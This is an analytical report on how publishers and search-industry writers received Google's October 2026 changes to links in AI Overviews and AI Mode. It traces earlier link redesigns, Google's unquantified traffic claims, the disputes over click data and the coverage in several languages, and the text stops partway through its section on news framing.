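# How publishers and the search industry received Google's October 2026 changes to links in AI search

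## What Google changed in October 2026

For most of its history, Google Search answered queries with a list of links to other people's pages. It now also offers AI-written answers through two features. AI Overviews are summaries shown on the ordinary results page. AI Mode is a conversational form of search that gives long answers and lets users ask follow-up questions. Both features link to websites, and on 15 October 2026 Google announced more links, higher placement for some of them and a more conspicuous design for others. Google, the search industry and publishers disagree about whether such changes send more readers to websites.

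AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users by June 2026 and AI Mode had more than one billion, according to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. Users can continue from an AI Overview into AI Mode without typing the question again, as Google explains in its help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*.

In a 2025 explainer, *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search*, Google described AI Overviews as most useful for complex questions that once took several searches, and said people could use the links to learn more. However, readers who get the gist from an overview may have no reason to visit the linked websites.

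### Why a site needs the click

A news site earns money by showing advertisements and selling subscriptions on its pages. Someone who reads a summary of its reporting on Google's page sees neither the advertisements nor the subscription offers. Two Google vice presidents, Stein and Zaidi (2025), wrote in *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* that Google's products send websites "billions of clicks per day" and drive revenue for them, so Google does not deny that visits are worth money.

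Publishers describe their relationship with Google as a trade in which they let it copy and index their pages in exchange for readers. Penske Media Corporation, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, is suing Google under antitrust law. In a February 2026 court filing, it argued that Google had "shattered the longstanding bargain", Search Engine Journal reported. An AI answer draws on the same pages as the old list of links, but readers can get what they need from the answer without visiting those pages.

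Arguments about these changes repeatedly use two measures, impressions and click-through rate (CTR). An impression is one showing of a link to a user, and CTR is the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions. What a publisher earns depends on total clicks, which equal impressions multiplied by CTR. If Google shows a link 10,000 times and 100 people click, the CTR is 1%. If Google then shows the link 20,000 times and 150 people click, the CTR falls to 0.75% even though the site gains 50 visits. CTR can also rise while total clicks fall, if Google shows the link less often. Adding links mostly increases impressions, while moving a link up the page or giving it a picture is meant to raise CTR.

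### The five changes

Hema Budaraju, a vice president of product management at Google, announced the changes in a post on the company's blog, *More ways to connect with the web from Search* (2026), which followed a similar post from May. Some of the changes were much further along than others.

| Change | Feature | Status on 15 October 2026 | What a click opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| More inline links, some placed higher | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Launching | The source's website |
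| Block of links to an official website | Probably both | Test | The official website |
| Link carousels in more regions and languages | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Expansion of an existing feature | A news article |
| Thumbnails on related-article links | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Announced without a test label | An article |
| Clickable publisher and creator names on videos | AI Mode only | Test | A Search profile, on Google |

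An inline link sits inside the text of an answer, beside the statement it supports. Google said it had already made "continued and substantial increases" in the number of these links, and that it was now changing its systems to move them higher in answers more often. Several outlets reported, slightly inaccurately, that Google would now show more of them. Digital Matters' *More Links in AI Mode and AI Overviews* (2026) distinguishes the earlier increase from the new change. Google did not disclose how many answers contain inline links or how much the number had grown, as Abu-Fadel (2026) noted in *Google adds more inline links across AI Search* for the trade site The Media Copilot.

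The official-website block is for queries where only one site, or very few, can do what the user wants. One of the published screenshots shows the example of an airline refund. Google puts each link at the top of the answer, with a line on why it could be useful.

Reporters differed on whether this block had launched and where it would appear. Barry Schwartz edits Search Engine Roundtable, a news site about search engine optimization (SEO), which means making pages easier to find. In *Google Updates Links In AI Mode & AI Overviews Again*, Schwartz (2026) wrote that Google "will show" one or two links to the right page, as if the feature had launched. Gangwar (2026), in *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites*, called it a test and placed it at the top of an AI Mode response. 石井 (2026), in *Google「AI による概要/AI モード」情報源WEBページにアクセスしやすく* on the Japanese blog Jetstream, also called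 it a test but wrote that it covered both AI Mode and AI Overviews.

Google said it was "testing" the section, so its status is clear, but its scope is less certain. Digital Matters and Gangwar both place the test in "Search AI experiences", which could include AI Overviews as well as AI Mode. That favors the Japanese reading. The published example comes from AI Mode, which may be why Gangwar narrowed the scope. Schwartz's is the only full account that gives a number of links (one or two).

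The test is a fairly modest change. According to Abu-Fadel, Google presented it as an extension of how it already treats searches for specific websites. A traditional results page would normally list the airline's own refund page at or near the top. The AI answer had taken that position, and the block restores the link to it.

Link carousels are rows of article cards that Google shows within AI answers on developing news topics. Gangwar dates their introduction to May 2026, whereas Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Also Gains Link Carousels For Developing Topics* (2026) reports that they arrived in AI Overviews in June and in AI Mode only in late August. On 15 October, Google announced that it was extending them to more countries and languages but did not name any, so publishers in markets without carousels could not know whether the change affected them.

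The carousels also use Preferred Sources, a setting that lets users choose sites they want to see more often in news results. Accounts differ on how they use it. Gangwar wrote that the carousels would "prioritize" a user's chosen outlets, while Abu-Fadel and Digital Matters wrote that they highlight them. The difference matters because highlighting helps a site only if it already appears in the carousel. When Google brought the setting to its AI features in May, it wrote in *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* about making links from chosen sources easy to spot, which sounds more like highlighting.

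Google said the number of people using this setting had grown more than sevenfold since the start of 2026, according to Abu-Fadel. None of the accounts includes a base figure. Sevenfold growth could mean an increase from 200,000 users to 1.4 million or from 20 million to 140 million, a difference that matters to a publisher deciding whether to ask its readers to pick it. The figure also counts only people who have used the setting and doesn't measure how often they click.

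The change to related-article links is mainly visual. These links appear at the end of some answers, in a section that Li (2026), in *Google AI Mode and AI Overview updates work to elevate links*, identifies as "Dive Deeper". Google said it would give them thumbnail images and "a more clickable design". It did not call this a test, but users did not all get it at once. Keverenge (2026), in *Google gives publishers more visibility in AI Mode*, reports that the section began rolling out in AI Mode around 24 November, almost six weeks after the announcement, and describes blue links with pictures and short descriptions below the AI response. Digital Matters advised site owners to mark 15 October in their traffic reports, which is sensible for measuring the effect of the inline links but too early for the thumbnails in AI Mode.

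The last item applies to video results in AI Mode, where Google had begun testing clickable names for creators and publishers that week. Clicking a name opens a Search profile, a Google page that gathers that creator's or publisher's work. Gangwar adds that these profiles were available only in the United States and only to creators with a sizable following, so most publishers could not have benefited even if the test had reached every user.

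Google gave no timetable for either test and released no click figures with the announcement.

### Where the links lead

Many links in Google's AI answers open pages on other people's sites. These include inline citations, carousel cards, related-article links and the official-website block. Google also puts links to its own pages in the same answers, and some of them look much like the links to other sites.

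Three weeks before the October announcement, *Google AI Overviews Have More Links, But Not All Reach The Web* (Southern, 2026, Search Engine Journal) pointed out that Google describes several link displays inside AI Overviews, and that they lead to different destinations. Counting all the links therefore overstates how many lead to other websites.

By the spring of 2025, Google was turning some words in AI Overviews into links to further Google searches. It confirmed this as a regular feature in a statement published in Search Engine Roundtable's *Official* (2025). Google compared the feature to "People also search for", its long-standing list of suggested queries, and said that its testing showed people found the links helpful and that it was also expanding links to the web. A linked phrase in the middle of a sentence could now lead to either a source or another results page.

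On 31 August 2026, Kerns (2026) reported in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* that some AI Overviews on desktop were opening at full length, with a box labeled "Ask anything". Typing in the box starts a session in AI Mode. Previously, users had to click "Show more" to reach the box. The longer summary also pushes the ordinary results further down the screen.

A less obvious version appeared three weeks later. *Google AI Overview Links Taking You To AI Mode Over Web Pages* (Schwartz, 2026) reports ordinary-looking links at the bottom of AI Overviews that open AI Mode with a follow-up question. Google also places related-article links at the bottom of answers, so a user who looks there for further reading may get another AI answer instead.

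The clickable names on videos are a mixed benefit for publishers. In the test, as Schwartz pointed out, clicking a publisher's name opens a Google page, and the user needs at least one more click to reach the publisher's own site. Some users will make that click, and a profile that gathers a publisher's work could win it regular readers over time. But counting clicks on the name as referral traffic (visits that reach a site through a link on another site) would give the wrong total, because some users won't go on to the publisher's site.

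The other four changes do better on this test because their links go to websites. Google's increase in inline links is the one change worth breaking down by destination, but that isn't possible without a figure for the increase.

### How Google picks the links

More room for links does not help a site that Google never selects. In November 2026, Google published an account of how it selects links, *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*. Schwartz (2026) reproduced the central part of it in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*.

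To produce an AI Overview, Google's systems take the ranked search results for the user's query, check that they are relevant, and pass snippets of those pages to the AI model. The model may then run related searches, which Google calls query fan-out. Google's guide for site owners gives the example of a person who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model might search for the best herbicides for lawns, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent weeds. A page can therefore get a link through a search that the user never typed. A page that ranks well for the original question may also compete with pages that specialize in one part of it.

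The model writes its answer from these results rather than relying only on what it learned in training. Google calls this step grounding. The systems then attach links to pages that support the answer's statements.

The October changes alter the last stage, display. Google's systems decide which of the supporting links to show and whether each appears as an icon in the text, a card in a group or an entry in an expandable carousel. They weigh the relevance and quality signals from ordinary ranking against the aims of a clear layout on desktop and mobile screens and a diverse set of sources. Because the systems choose among the supporting pages, it seems a page can support an answer without getting a visible link. Google says it aims to show links where they are most helpful to people exploring a topic. Schwartz's extract does not explicitly list the chance that someone will click among the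 criteria.

To be eligible for a link in AI answers, a page must be in Google's index and qualify to appear in ordinary search with a snippet. The site must also be included in the AI features through Search Console, Google's free tool for site owners to track how their pages perform. A publisher that uses the control there to keep its content out of AI answers also gives up the links. Google tells site owners to ignore most of the tricks in circulation, such as creating special files for AI systems, rewriting articles for machines and cutting text into small pieces. It advises them to publish original work that readers cannot find everywhere else.

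Google also states that the AI features are integrated directly with its core ranking and quality systems. In November, Google began a core update, a broad revision of how it ranks pages, and a couple of days later it announced another Search update, Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Schwartz complained that if the systems are that closely connected, the two updates should probably not overlap. The redesigned "Dive Deeper" links also began to roll out in AI Mode in November, so a publisher whose Google traffic changed late that month had three possible causes to tell apart.

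## Google's earlier link updates and the claims made for them

When Google announced the October changes, Schwartz wrote that it had updated its links "for the umpteenth time", but he did not list the earlier updates. From August 2024 to August 2026, Google announced nine rounds of changes to the number, position or appearance of links to websites in AI Overviews or AI Mode. This count is based on Google's announcements and dated trade press reports, and excludes designs that users noticed in tests but Google never announced.

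| Date | Change | Google's stated reason | Evidence Google offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Links to the right of AI Overviews on desktop | More ways to visit relevant sites | More traffic than the previous design (claimed in October 2024); no figure |
| October 2024 | Links inside the text of AI Overviews | Easier to visit sites of interest | More traffic than the previous design; no figure |
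| August 2025 | Link carousels in AI Mode on desktop; better-placed inline links | Encourage "onward exploration" | People "more likely to click" links with context; no figure |
| December 2025 | More inline links in AI Mode, with a new design; short introductions to some links | Help people explore the web | None for these changes |
| February 2026 | Pop-ups with links when the cursor rests on a source; larger link icons | Let people jump straight to a website | "More engaging" in testing; no figure |
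| March 2026 | More links to recipe sites in AI Mode | Response to feedback | None reported |
| 6 May 2026 | Five changes, including subscription labels and more inline links | Help people find relevant sites and original work | Subscribers "significantly more likely to click" labeled links; no figure |
| 27 May 2026 | Preferred Sources labels in AI answers; carousels for developing topics | Make trusted sources easy to spot | People "twice as likely" to click through to a Preferred Source |
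| 25 August 2026 | Carousels for developing topics reach AI Mode | Connect people with original coverage | None |

Google announced two rounds of link updates in late summer and autumn 2024, one in August 2025, and then six in less than nine months. The pace increased partly because Google now had a second product to update, AI Mode. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Tests Anchor Text & URL Base Links* (2025), AI Mode started with tiny paperclip icons for links, so Google could later bring over designs from AI Overviews and announce them as new.

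Announcement dates are only a rough guide to when users saw a change. Google announced the short introductions on 10 December 2025, but Search Engine Roundtable later added a live example to its article *Google AI Mode Links Updated & Adds Contextual Introductions* (2025), saying the feature was "maybe rolling out in February 2026". A similar delay probably explains why some accounts date the carousels for developing topics to May and others to June.

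### The traffic claims of 2024

AI Overviews launched in the United States in May 2024, with their links at the bottom. In August, Google moved the links into a panel to the right of the summary on desktop screens. Mobile users could open the same list by tapping the site icons in the corner. Google's *New ways to connect to the web with AI Overviews* also said that a test of links within the text was already "driving higher traffic to publisher sites". It did not give the size of the increase, the number of searches in the test or how long the test ran.

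Google released the in-text links worldwide in early October. This time it gave a baseline for its claim, telling the trade press that traffic to supporting websites had risen "compared to the previous design", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overview Ads, New Link Format, AI Organized Search Results* (2024). Later that month, Google's *AI Overviews in Search are coming to Canada* (2024) extended the claim to the right-hand panel.

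So the baseline was an older AI Overview, as the technology site The Decoder had guessed in August. A publisher would rather know how the new design compares with a results page that has no AI Overview. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 searches led to 400 website visits when Google showed only ordinary results, 200 after it added an AI Overview, and 220 after it redesigned the links. Google could truthfully report a 10% gain over the previous design, even though websites would still get 45% fewer visits than before the AI Overview was added.

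The claim is also limited to "supporting websites", the sites that the overview links to. If the new links took some of their clicks from ordinary results lower on the page, these sites would gain clicks even if websites as a whole did not.

Google also said that clicks from pages with AI Overviews were of "higher quality", meaning that people were likely to spend more time on the site they reached. It repeated this claim in March 2025 to the media trade publication Digiday, which noted that Google had provided no data. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Said It Made Updates To AI Overviews Links In May* (2025) asked how Google could know this, since it had often said that it did not use data from Google Analytics, its tool for measuring website visits. Google's statement to Digiday does not answer that question.

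The same article makes a weaker main complaint, that Google claimed link updates in May 2024 that came only in August. The Digiday passage it reproduces refers to updates made *since* AI Overviews went live in May, which is consistent with updates in August and October.

### From traffic to engagement

Google next updated the links in AI Mode. On 25 August 2025, Robby Stein, Google's vice president of product for Search, posted a thread on X about getting people to click (Search Engine Journal, 2025). Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2025) reproduces the thread in full. Google had added link carousels to AI Mode answers on desktop, with mobile to follow, and was updating its model to improve the inline links. Stein called showing more inline links the company's "long term north star" and promised a wider test of Web Guide, an experimental results page on which AI sorts links into topics.

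As evidence, Stein said that people prefer links embedded in the answer, and are more likely to click them, when they have more context about where the links go. The claim about clicks is plausible, but he did not say how much more likely people were to click, or which other links Google had compared. He also said that Google trains the model to understand where and when people are most likely to want to leave for another site. That would be hard to do without some record of what people click, so Google probably had plenty of click data.

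Google carried out part of the plan in December. Stein and Zaidi announced more inline links in AI Mode, a new design for them, and "contextual introductions", short statements of why a link might be worth visiting. Search Engine Land's *Google updates links in AI Mode and expands Web Guide test* presented these as the features Stein had promised in August. Stein and Zaidi cited no test of the links or the introductions. The only result they gave was for Preferred Sources, where people click through to a site "twice as much on average" after picking it.

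That doubling is the only effect size in two years of Google's announcements. In December 2025 the setting worked in Top Stories, the block of news articles on the ordinary results page, where it makes Google show more from the chosen sites. If Google shows someone twice as many links to a newspaper and the click-through rate stays the same, clicks double, even if the person likes the newspaper no more than before. When Google brought the setting to its AI features in May 2026, it changed the wording to say people were "twice as likely to click through". But for AI answers Google described a label on links, which would not by itself produce more links, so the gain from Top Stories may not carry over. People also pick sites they already like, and Google did not say whether it had allowed for that.

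Google's other figures for the setting count the different sites that people have chosen, and a site is counted even if only one person picks it. The total was nearly 90,000 in December 2025, more than 345,000 in May 2026 and more than 600,000 by 20 August, when *Personalize the content you see on Search, Discover, and News* (Loew, 2026) announced a button that publishers can put on their own pages. Some of the growth came from wider availability. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, Google launched the setting only in the United States and India in August 2025, opened it to English-language users worldwide in December, and planned to add other languages early in 2026. The sevenfold rise in users that Google reported in October 2026 also covers the period of this expansion.

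The February 2026 pop-ups are perhaps the clearest improvement in the series. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Tests Hover Style Inline Links* (2025) explains that clicking a link icon in the older AI Mode design only highlighted the sources at the side of the answer, leaving the user to find and click the right one. In the new design, a group of links opens under the cursor on desktop. Stein said testing had shown this to be "more engaging". Search Engine Roundtable (2026) welcomed the change and expected it to produce more clicks than the old one, but regretted that Google had released no data.

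Google did not define "engaging", which is a looser word than "traffic". It could mean visiting websites, spending time on Google's page, or interacting with the pop-ups. The pop-ups open whenever the cursor rests on a group of links, so a measure that included openings would go up even if nobody visited a website.

A small change followed in early March, when Google let AI Mode users tap on a dish to see links to relevant recipe sites. Google said it was responding to feedback, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2026).

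The May announcement was the largest of the nine. Budaraju (2026), in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, listed these changes:

- suggested articles at the end of many answers, on different sides of the topic
- labels on links from news outlets to which the user subscribes
- previews of forum discussions and social media posts, with the name of the creator or community
- more inline links, placed right beside the relevant text
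- a preview on desktop that shows a website's name or a page's title when the cursor rests on an inline link

Google's reason for the last item was that people might hesitate to click a link if they are not sure where it leads. It did not report how often they hesitate or whether the previews helped. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Improves Links Within AI Mode & AI Overviews In 5 Ways* (2026) notes that some of the five changes had already appeared in tests. Google therefore had the chance to measure them before launch.

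Google reported a test result only for the subscription labels, saying that in "early testing" people were "significantly more likely to click" links labeled as their subscriptions. This could describe two different comparisons. Google may have shown subscribers the same links with and without the label, in which case the label caused the difference. Or it may have compared labeled links with all the others in the answer, and the result could simply mean that people like to read newspapers they pay for. "Significantly" is also unclear, because a statistically significant difference can be tiny if the sample is large enough. The result applies only to people with a news subscription that Google can recognize, which requires the publisher to help connect the accounts.

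Google offered no test results when the carousels for developing topics reached AI Mode in August. Stein's example, a search about gold bars found in Belgium, showed three article cards near the top of the answer, each with a picture, headline, source and date. Search Engine Journal's *Google Brings Developing-Topic Link Carousels To AI Mode* suggested that cards this size might attract more clicks than small citations. It also noted that Search Console had no filter for the carousel, so publishers could not check whether they did.

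In July 2026, John Shehata, the chief executive of NewzDash, found Top Stories carousels inside AI Overviews on 15.5% of trending news queries in the United States, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Top Stories Inside AI Overviews Means For Publishers And Brands*. The share across all searches is presumably much lower, since the carousels are probably most common on trending news.

Google did not publish sample sizes or methods for any of the test results it cited in these nine rounds. The results may still be sound, because Google can test a design on a very large number of searches, and moving a link from the bottom of a summary into the text probably makes some difference. But outsiders cannot tell whether a gain was 1% or 50%, and after 2024 Google stopped saying that new link designs had increased traffic to websites.

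### Changes that could reduce visits

During the same period, Google made or tested other changes that kept people on its pages for longer.

In January 2026, Google changed the "Show more" button in AI Overviews on mobile so that it opened AI Mode instead of the rest of the summary. By April, Google was testing this on desktop too, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Testing Jumping To AI Mode Directly From AIOs ON DESKTOP* (2026). Follow-up questions also led straight to AI Mode. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bad News* quotes Stein's explanation that people in Google's tests preferred an experience that "flows naturally into a conversation". Google promised that this experience would include "prominent links".

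In March, Google tested a change to some brand-name links in AI Mode answers. These links had opened the brand's website, but in the test they opened a card over the answer, and the user had to click again to reach the site. Brodie Clark, who reports on Google's tests, spotted the change. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Tests Changing Some Links To Overlay Cards* (2026) quoted no explanation from Google, but guessed that the company wanted these links to match the pop-ups it had introduced in February.

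If that guess is right, the same pop-up design brought readers closer to the website when it was added to a source icon that had only highlighted a list, but put an extra step in their way when it was added to a brand name that had linked directly to a site. Search Engine Roundtable treated the loss of clicks as obvious and put it in the headline. A loss is likely, because some people give up at every extra step, but nobody outside Google had figures for this test either. Some of the lost visits might have come from people who did not mean to leave the answer.

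The August change that made some AI Overviews open at full length on desktop probably matters more, because it affects the whole results page. Google confirmed the change on 28 August. It told Search Engine Roundtable that overviews "may dynamically expand" on topics where its systems judged this most useful (*Google AI Overviews Pushing Searchers Into AI Mode, Drops Show More Button*, 2026). Stein added that the expansion stops if someone has already started scrolling, so that they do not lose their place, and that Google was still testing and tuning it.

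As DesignRush (2026) pointed out, the old button made people decide whether to read more of the summary or scroll down to the links. Now the full answer is already open, so nothing prompts that decision. When Android Authority (2026) looked up definitions on the desktop version of Google, many of the overviews filled the entire browser window and pushed the ordinary results out of sight.

Google also cited research to support the expansion, saying that users found Search more helpful and would "engage deeper in follow-up exploration". Neither finding is about visits to websites. A follow-up question to AI Mode would presumably count as exploration, and so might a click on a source, but the two have opposite effects on a publisher. The word "engaging" in February has the same problem, because Google can report higher engagement whether a change sends people to websites or keeps them on Google.

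In November, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search Expanding AI Overview Definitions By Default* that the full-length version had spread to all searches for definitions. Android Authority's test suggests that this was already true on desktop at the end of August. Dictionaries and other reference sites have the most to lose from this change. But many people who look up a word would never have clicked on a result, so the number of results Google pushes off the screen will overstate the number of visits these sites lose.

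### Counting the updates

Nine is a reasonable count, but the total depends on what counts as a separate update. Treating August and December 2025 as a single update, promised and then delivered, and doing the same with the May and August 2026 carousels leaves seven. Adding the Preferred Sources button of August 2026 to the nine makes ten, although the button is a tool for recruiting readers and does not change how links look. The October changes were therefore between the eighth update and the eleventh.

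"Umpteenth" is a fair description, because the trade press also reported tests of blue text links in AI Overviews in November 2024, several link formats in AI Mode in April 2025, and a huge block of source cards in March 2026, which Search Engine Roundtable suspected was a bug (*Google Tests Huge Block of Citations at Bottom of AI Overviews*, 2026).

Google may keep redesigning the links because people keep ignoring them. It may also just be developing them as it does any product, by testing a design, releasing it to some users, extending it to other countries and features, and starting on the next one, as it did with the pop-ups. Google tested those in AI Mode in December 2025 and in AI Overviews in early February, then released them generally two weeks later.

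The history of inline links fits both readings. Google announced more or better ones in August 2025, December 2025, May 2026 and October 2026. It would have little reason to keep adding them if it had found that they brought no clicks, unless it mainly wanted to answer its critics. But the repeated announcements also suggest that the earlier updates had not solved the problem.

Both readings can be true at once. In the invented example above, websites originally received 400 visits, and a redesign raised the number from 200 to 220. If each later redesign also raised visits by 10%, it would take eight redesigns in all to get back above 400. Google could truthfully report an increase after each of the first seven and still be sending websites fewer visitors than it did before AI Overviews.

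## How search specialists responded

Barry Schwartz published his article on the changes in Search Engine Roundtable at noon New York time on 15 October, the same minute Google announced them. Most of the article is a plain list of the changes, with screenshots. But Schwartz opened it by calling this the "umpteenth" update, and wrote that it felt as if Google's efforts to get people to click "continue to fail".

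Nobody outside Google could have known at that moment how the new links would perform, so he can only have been judging the earlier ones. He gave no measurements for those either. The article contains no click counts, website traffic figures or outside research.

Schwartz also did not say what he would count as failure. He may have meant that people ignore the links however Google designs them, or that people click them more than they used to, but not enough to make up for the visits websites have lost to AI answers. Only the second meaning is compatible with Google's 2024 claim that its redesigned links brought more traffic than the old ones.

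His impression still has some value, because he has probably watched Google's link designs as closely as anyone outside the company. Search Engine Roundtable credited him with more than 39,000 articles by that day. But he watches the pages Google shows, which don't reveal how many people click.

Schwartz commended Google for trying, then said it should add clicks to the AI performance reports in Search Console if it wanted to show that its efforts were real. Google told him that it was still working out with site owners which metrics would help them most, and that it would add more over time. Schwartz answered that clicks were the most helpful metric, and also "the number one metric for Google Ads".

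The comparison with advertising is a good one. Google reports clicks to advertisers, who want visitors, so it can hardly be unsure whether click data is useful to others who want the same thing. But Schwartz's headline that Google "Won't Show Click Data" was stronger than the reply he quoted, since Google had neither promised the data nor refused it. Google added click data on 1 December, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*, two days after an anonymous source had told him it was coming (*Google Search Console To Add Click Data For Generative AI Features Report*, 2026).

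### How Schwartz's verdict changed

Schwartz had been much kinder in February, when Google released its pop-up links. He wrote in Search Engine Roundtable that they should make people more likely to visit websites, "at least more than the older version". He added that many others also saw an improvement, and included a post by Lily Ray, a well-known SEO specialist, who was "REALLY hoping it sticks". He mentioned the lack of data only in passing: "I'd love to see the data but you know..."

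In May, he liked some of Google's five changes and was glad that Google was releasing them. That Search Engine Roundtable article contains no request for click data, but by October the headline mentioned that the data was missing.

His February and October statements do not strictly contradict each other. In February he was comparing one link design with another, and in October he was judging whether all the redesigns together had worked, so he could think that each one was an improvement and that the series had still failed. But "continue to fail" covers the designs he had praised, and he did not return to his February prediction, which he could not check because he had no click data.

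Events between May and October probably explain most of the change. In late August, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries* that some overviews were opening at full length and pushing the ordinary results down. On 22 September he covered the ordinary-looking links that open AI Mode. A day later, in *Google AI Overviews Showing More External Links* (2026), he wrote, "all I do now is share how Google is less likely to link out". So he had largely made up his mind three weeks before the October changes.

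The AI performance reports may also have played a part. In February, anyone who wanted data had to ask Google to publish the results of its own tests, which it rarely does. In October, Schwartz could ask for one more metric in an existing report.

### The rest of the trade press

Matt Southern's article for Search Engine Journal also appeared in the same minute as Google's post, so Google had presumably briefed both reporters in advance. Southern's (2026) headline, *Google Puts Inline Links Higher In More AI Search Responses*, was neutral, and it was more exact than much of the coverage because it emphasized the links' position rather than their number.

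In May, when Schwartz was still pleased, Southern had already complained about the missing data. He wrote in Search Engine Journal that Google was adding more ways to click without providing the data publishers need to judge the impact. He said this left site owners "in a familiar place", having to measure the effect in their own analytics once the new links reached their readers. He also warned them not to read much into early results. Google had not said which countries, languages or sites most of the changes covered, or when they would arrive.

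This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because analytics tools generally record that a visitor came from Google but not whether they clicked on an AI answer or an ordinary result. Consider a hypothetical site that gets 10,000 visits a week from Google, 500 of them from AI answers. If a new design raises those 500 by a fifth, the site gains 100 visits, or 1% of its Google traffic. Most sites would not notice this among normal weekly variation. Marking 15 October in the traffic reports, as Digital Matters advised, does not solve this problem.

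Google's other changes make the effect of the links harder to measure. In February, Search Engine Journal's weekly column, *Google AI Mode Link Update, Click Share Data & ChatGPT Fan-Outs*, covered the pop-up links alongside data showing that text ads' share of clicks was growing at the expense of ordinary results. A site could therefore gain visits from better links in AI answers, lose more to ads, and conclude from its analytics that the links had no effect.

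The lack of click figures was the most common theme on the first day. In Germany, the web design magazine Dr. Web mentioned it in its headline. Seyfferth (2026), in *Google setzt mehr Links in AI Overviews und AI Mode*, wrote that Google was adding links but giving no numbers, and that the problem was measurement. In The Media Copilot, Abu-Fadel wrote that the changes gave publishers more opportunities to appear in Google's AI products, but that Google had not shown that any of them would increase referral traffic. (An AI system drafted that article and Abu-Fadel edited it.) These writers had all read the same announcement, which contained no click figures, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the links fail.

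Abu-Fadel also seems to have been the only one to point out that Google did not explain how it would judge whether the changes had succeeded. Google said only that it would keep refining them "based on what works best". In a May post addressed to people who use Search, it had ended a similar sentence with "what works best for you". If that is still the standard, Google could call a design a success because searchers like it, even if publishers get no more visits.

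The favorable comments were mostly about earlier updates. When Google added links to AI Mode in December 2025, Search Engine Land called the encouragement to click "welcome" and hoped it would bring websites more traffic, though it did not predict how much. It also wanted Google to offer Web Guide, the experimental page that sorts links by topic, to more people without making them sign up for a test. Search Engine Roundtable covered the same update with little comment.

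The coverage also comes from fewer people than the number of outlets suggests. Schwartz is executive editor of Search Engine Roundtable and news editor of Search Engine Land, and Southern wrote much of Search Engine Journal's coverage of these changes. SEO specialists also have a stake in the changes because they earn their living by getting websites visitors from search. Search Engine Land belongs to Semrush, which sells SEO software. These interests don't make the specialists' complaints wrong, but they help explain why specialists judge a link by the clicks it brings, while Google also talks about how helpful or engaging its pages are.

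### The objection to links that stay on Google

Schwartz's one specific objection to the October changes was that the clickable names on videos lead to a Google page first. He made the point briefly, in the last item of his list.

This description of the test is correct, but it is less clear whether the test reduces visits to publishers. The names were apparently not clickable before, so the test adds an indirect route to a publisher's work. A publisher loses a visit only when someone who would otherwise have gone straight to its site or video clicks the name instead.

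The complaint was more justified in September, when Gagan Ghotra, who posts about SEO on X, noticed links in AI Overviews that open AI Mode. Schwartz reported that Ghotra called them "another tactic" to push people from the usual results into AI Mode. A Search profile at least displays the publisher's name and work, whereas these links lead to another AI answer that may not cite the publisher. Ghotra's video shows where the links go, but his claim about Google's motive is an inference, and a reasonable one, since Google had been adding ways into AI Mode all year.

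Southern's September article in Search Engine Journal on link destinations explained how Search Console counts the different kinds of links. That explanation is probably more useful to a site owner than the argument over motives.

### Two counts of the links

The trade press published two measurements of the links in AI Overviews, but none of clicks. Both came from Peec AI, a company that tracks AI search results, and they seem to conflict.

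In September, Malte Landwehr of Peec AI reported that the share of AI Overviews containing external links had jumped from almost 0% to more than 25%. His finding supports Google's statement three weeks later that it had increased inline links. Schwartz wrote that the finding didn't "feel" right to him, but he published it because it contradicted his usual reporting. He also disclosed a small investment in Peec AI and said he had told the company he would cover it less often as a result.

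But the starting point of almost 0% is odd, because Google had added links to the text of AI Overviews worldwide in October 2024. Peec AI probably counted a narrower type of link, perhaps only words in the answer that link to a website and not the small source icons.

A second count, by David Konitzny, also of Peec AI, measured how far down the first inline link appears. It was in the first third of the answer in 76.8% of AI Overviews on 21 September, but in only 51.8% on 20 November. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Pushing Links In AI Overviews Further Down The AI-Generated Answer*, called this "pretty wild" after everything Google's executives had said about loving links. Midway through that period, Google had announced that it would place inline links higher more often. Konitzny saw noticeable drops around 9 October, before the announcement, and around 30 October, after it.

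In late September, just over 25% of AI Overviews had an external link, while 76.8% had an inline link in the first third. If both figures refer to the same type of link, they cannot both be shares of all AI Overviews. The 76.8% is most likely a share of only those overviews that have an inline link, so the two counts may not show that Google did the reverse of what it announced.

If so, the share could fall even while more overviews gained an early link. In September, 250 of every 1,000 AI Overviews had inline links, and 76.8% of those, or 192, had a link in the first third. If Google had put links in 500 of every 1,000 by November (an invented figure), 51.8% of those, or 259, would have a link in the first third, 67 more than before. But if the number with links had stayed at 250, only about 130 would have an early link, and Google would have moved links down.

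Shorter overviews would also lower the share even if Google moved no links, because a link that appears after 90 words is in the first third of a 300-word answer but in the second third of a 240-word answer. Schwartz's article does not say how many searches Peec AI checked, what kind they were, or whether the answers changed in length.

Konitzny's figures are still the best public reason to doubt that links moved up in AI Overviews after 15 October. They do not cover AI Mode, to which Google's announcement also applied. A link further down probably gets fewer clicks, but how many fewer depends on how far people read, which Peec AI did not measure.

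## How news outlets in different languages framed the changes

Reporters outside the search trade mostly agreed on what Google had changed but explained it differently. Some described the changes as a convenience for users. Others discussed them in the context of publishers' falling traffic, and a few headlines gave that decline as the cause or came close to doing so.

A web search turned up 13 articles on the October changes, published between 15 and 24 October 2026 by technology and general news outlets in seven languages. This sample can show some of the explanations reporters used, but not how common each one was.

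### Links as a convenience

Most consumer technology sites presented the links as a help to Google users. At Android Authority, Gangwar promised readers an easier way to find the websites "you're actually looking for". 石井, writing in Japanese, similarly said the links made it easier to reach the pages behind an AI answer. At 9to5Google, Li wrote that Google was "continuing" earlier work, and linked to the site's report on the May announcement.

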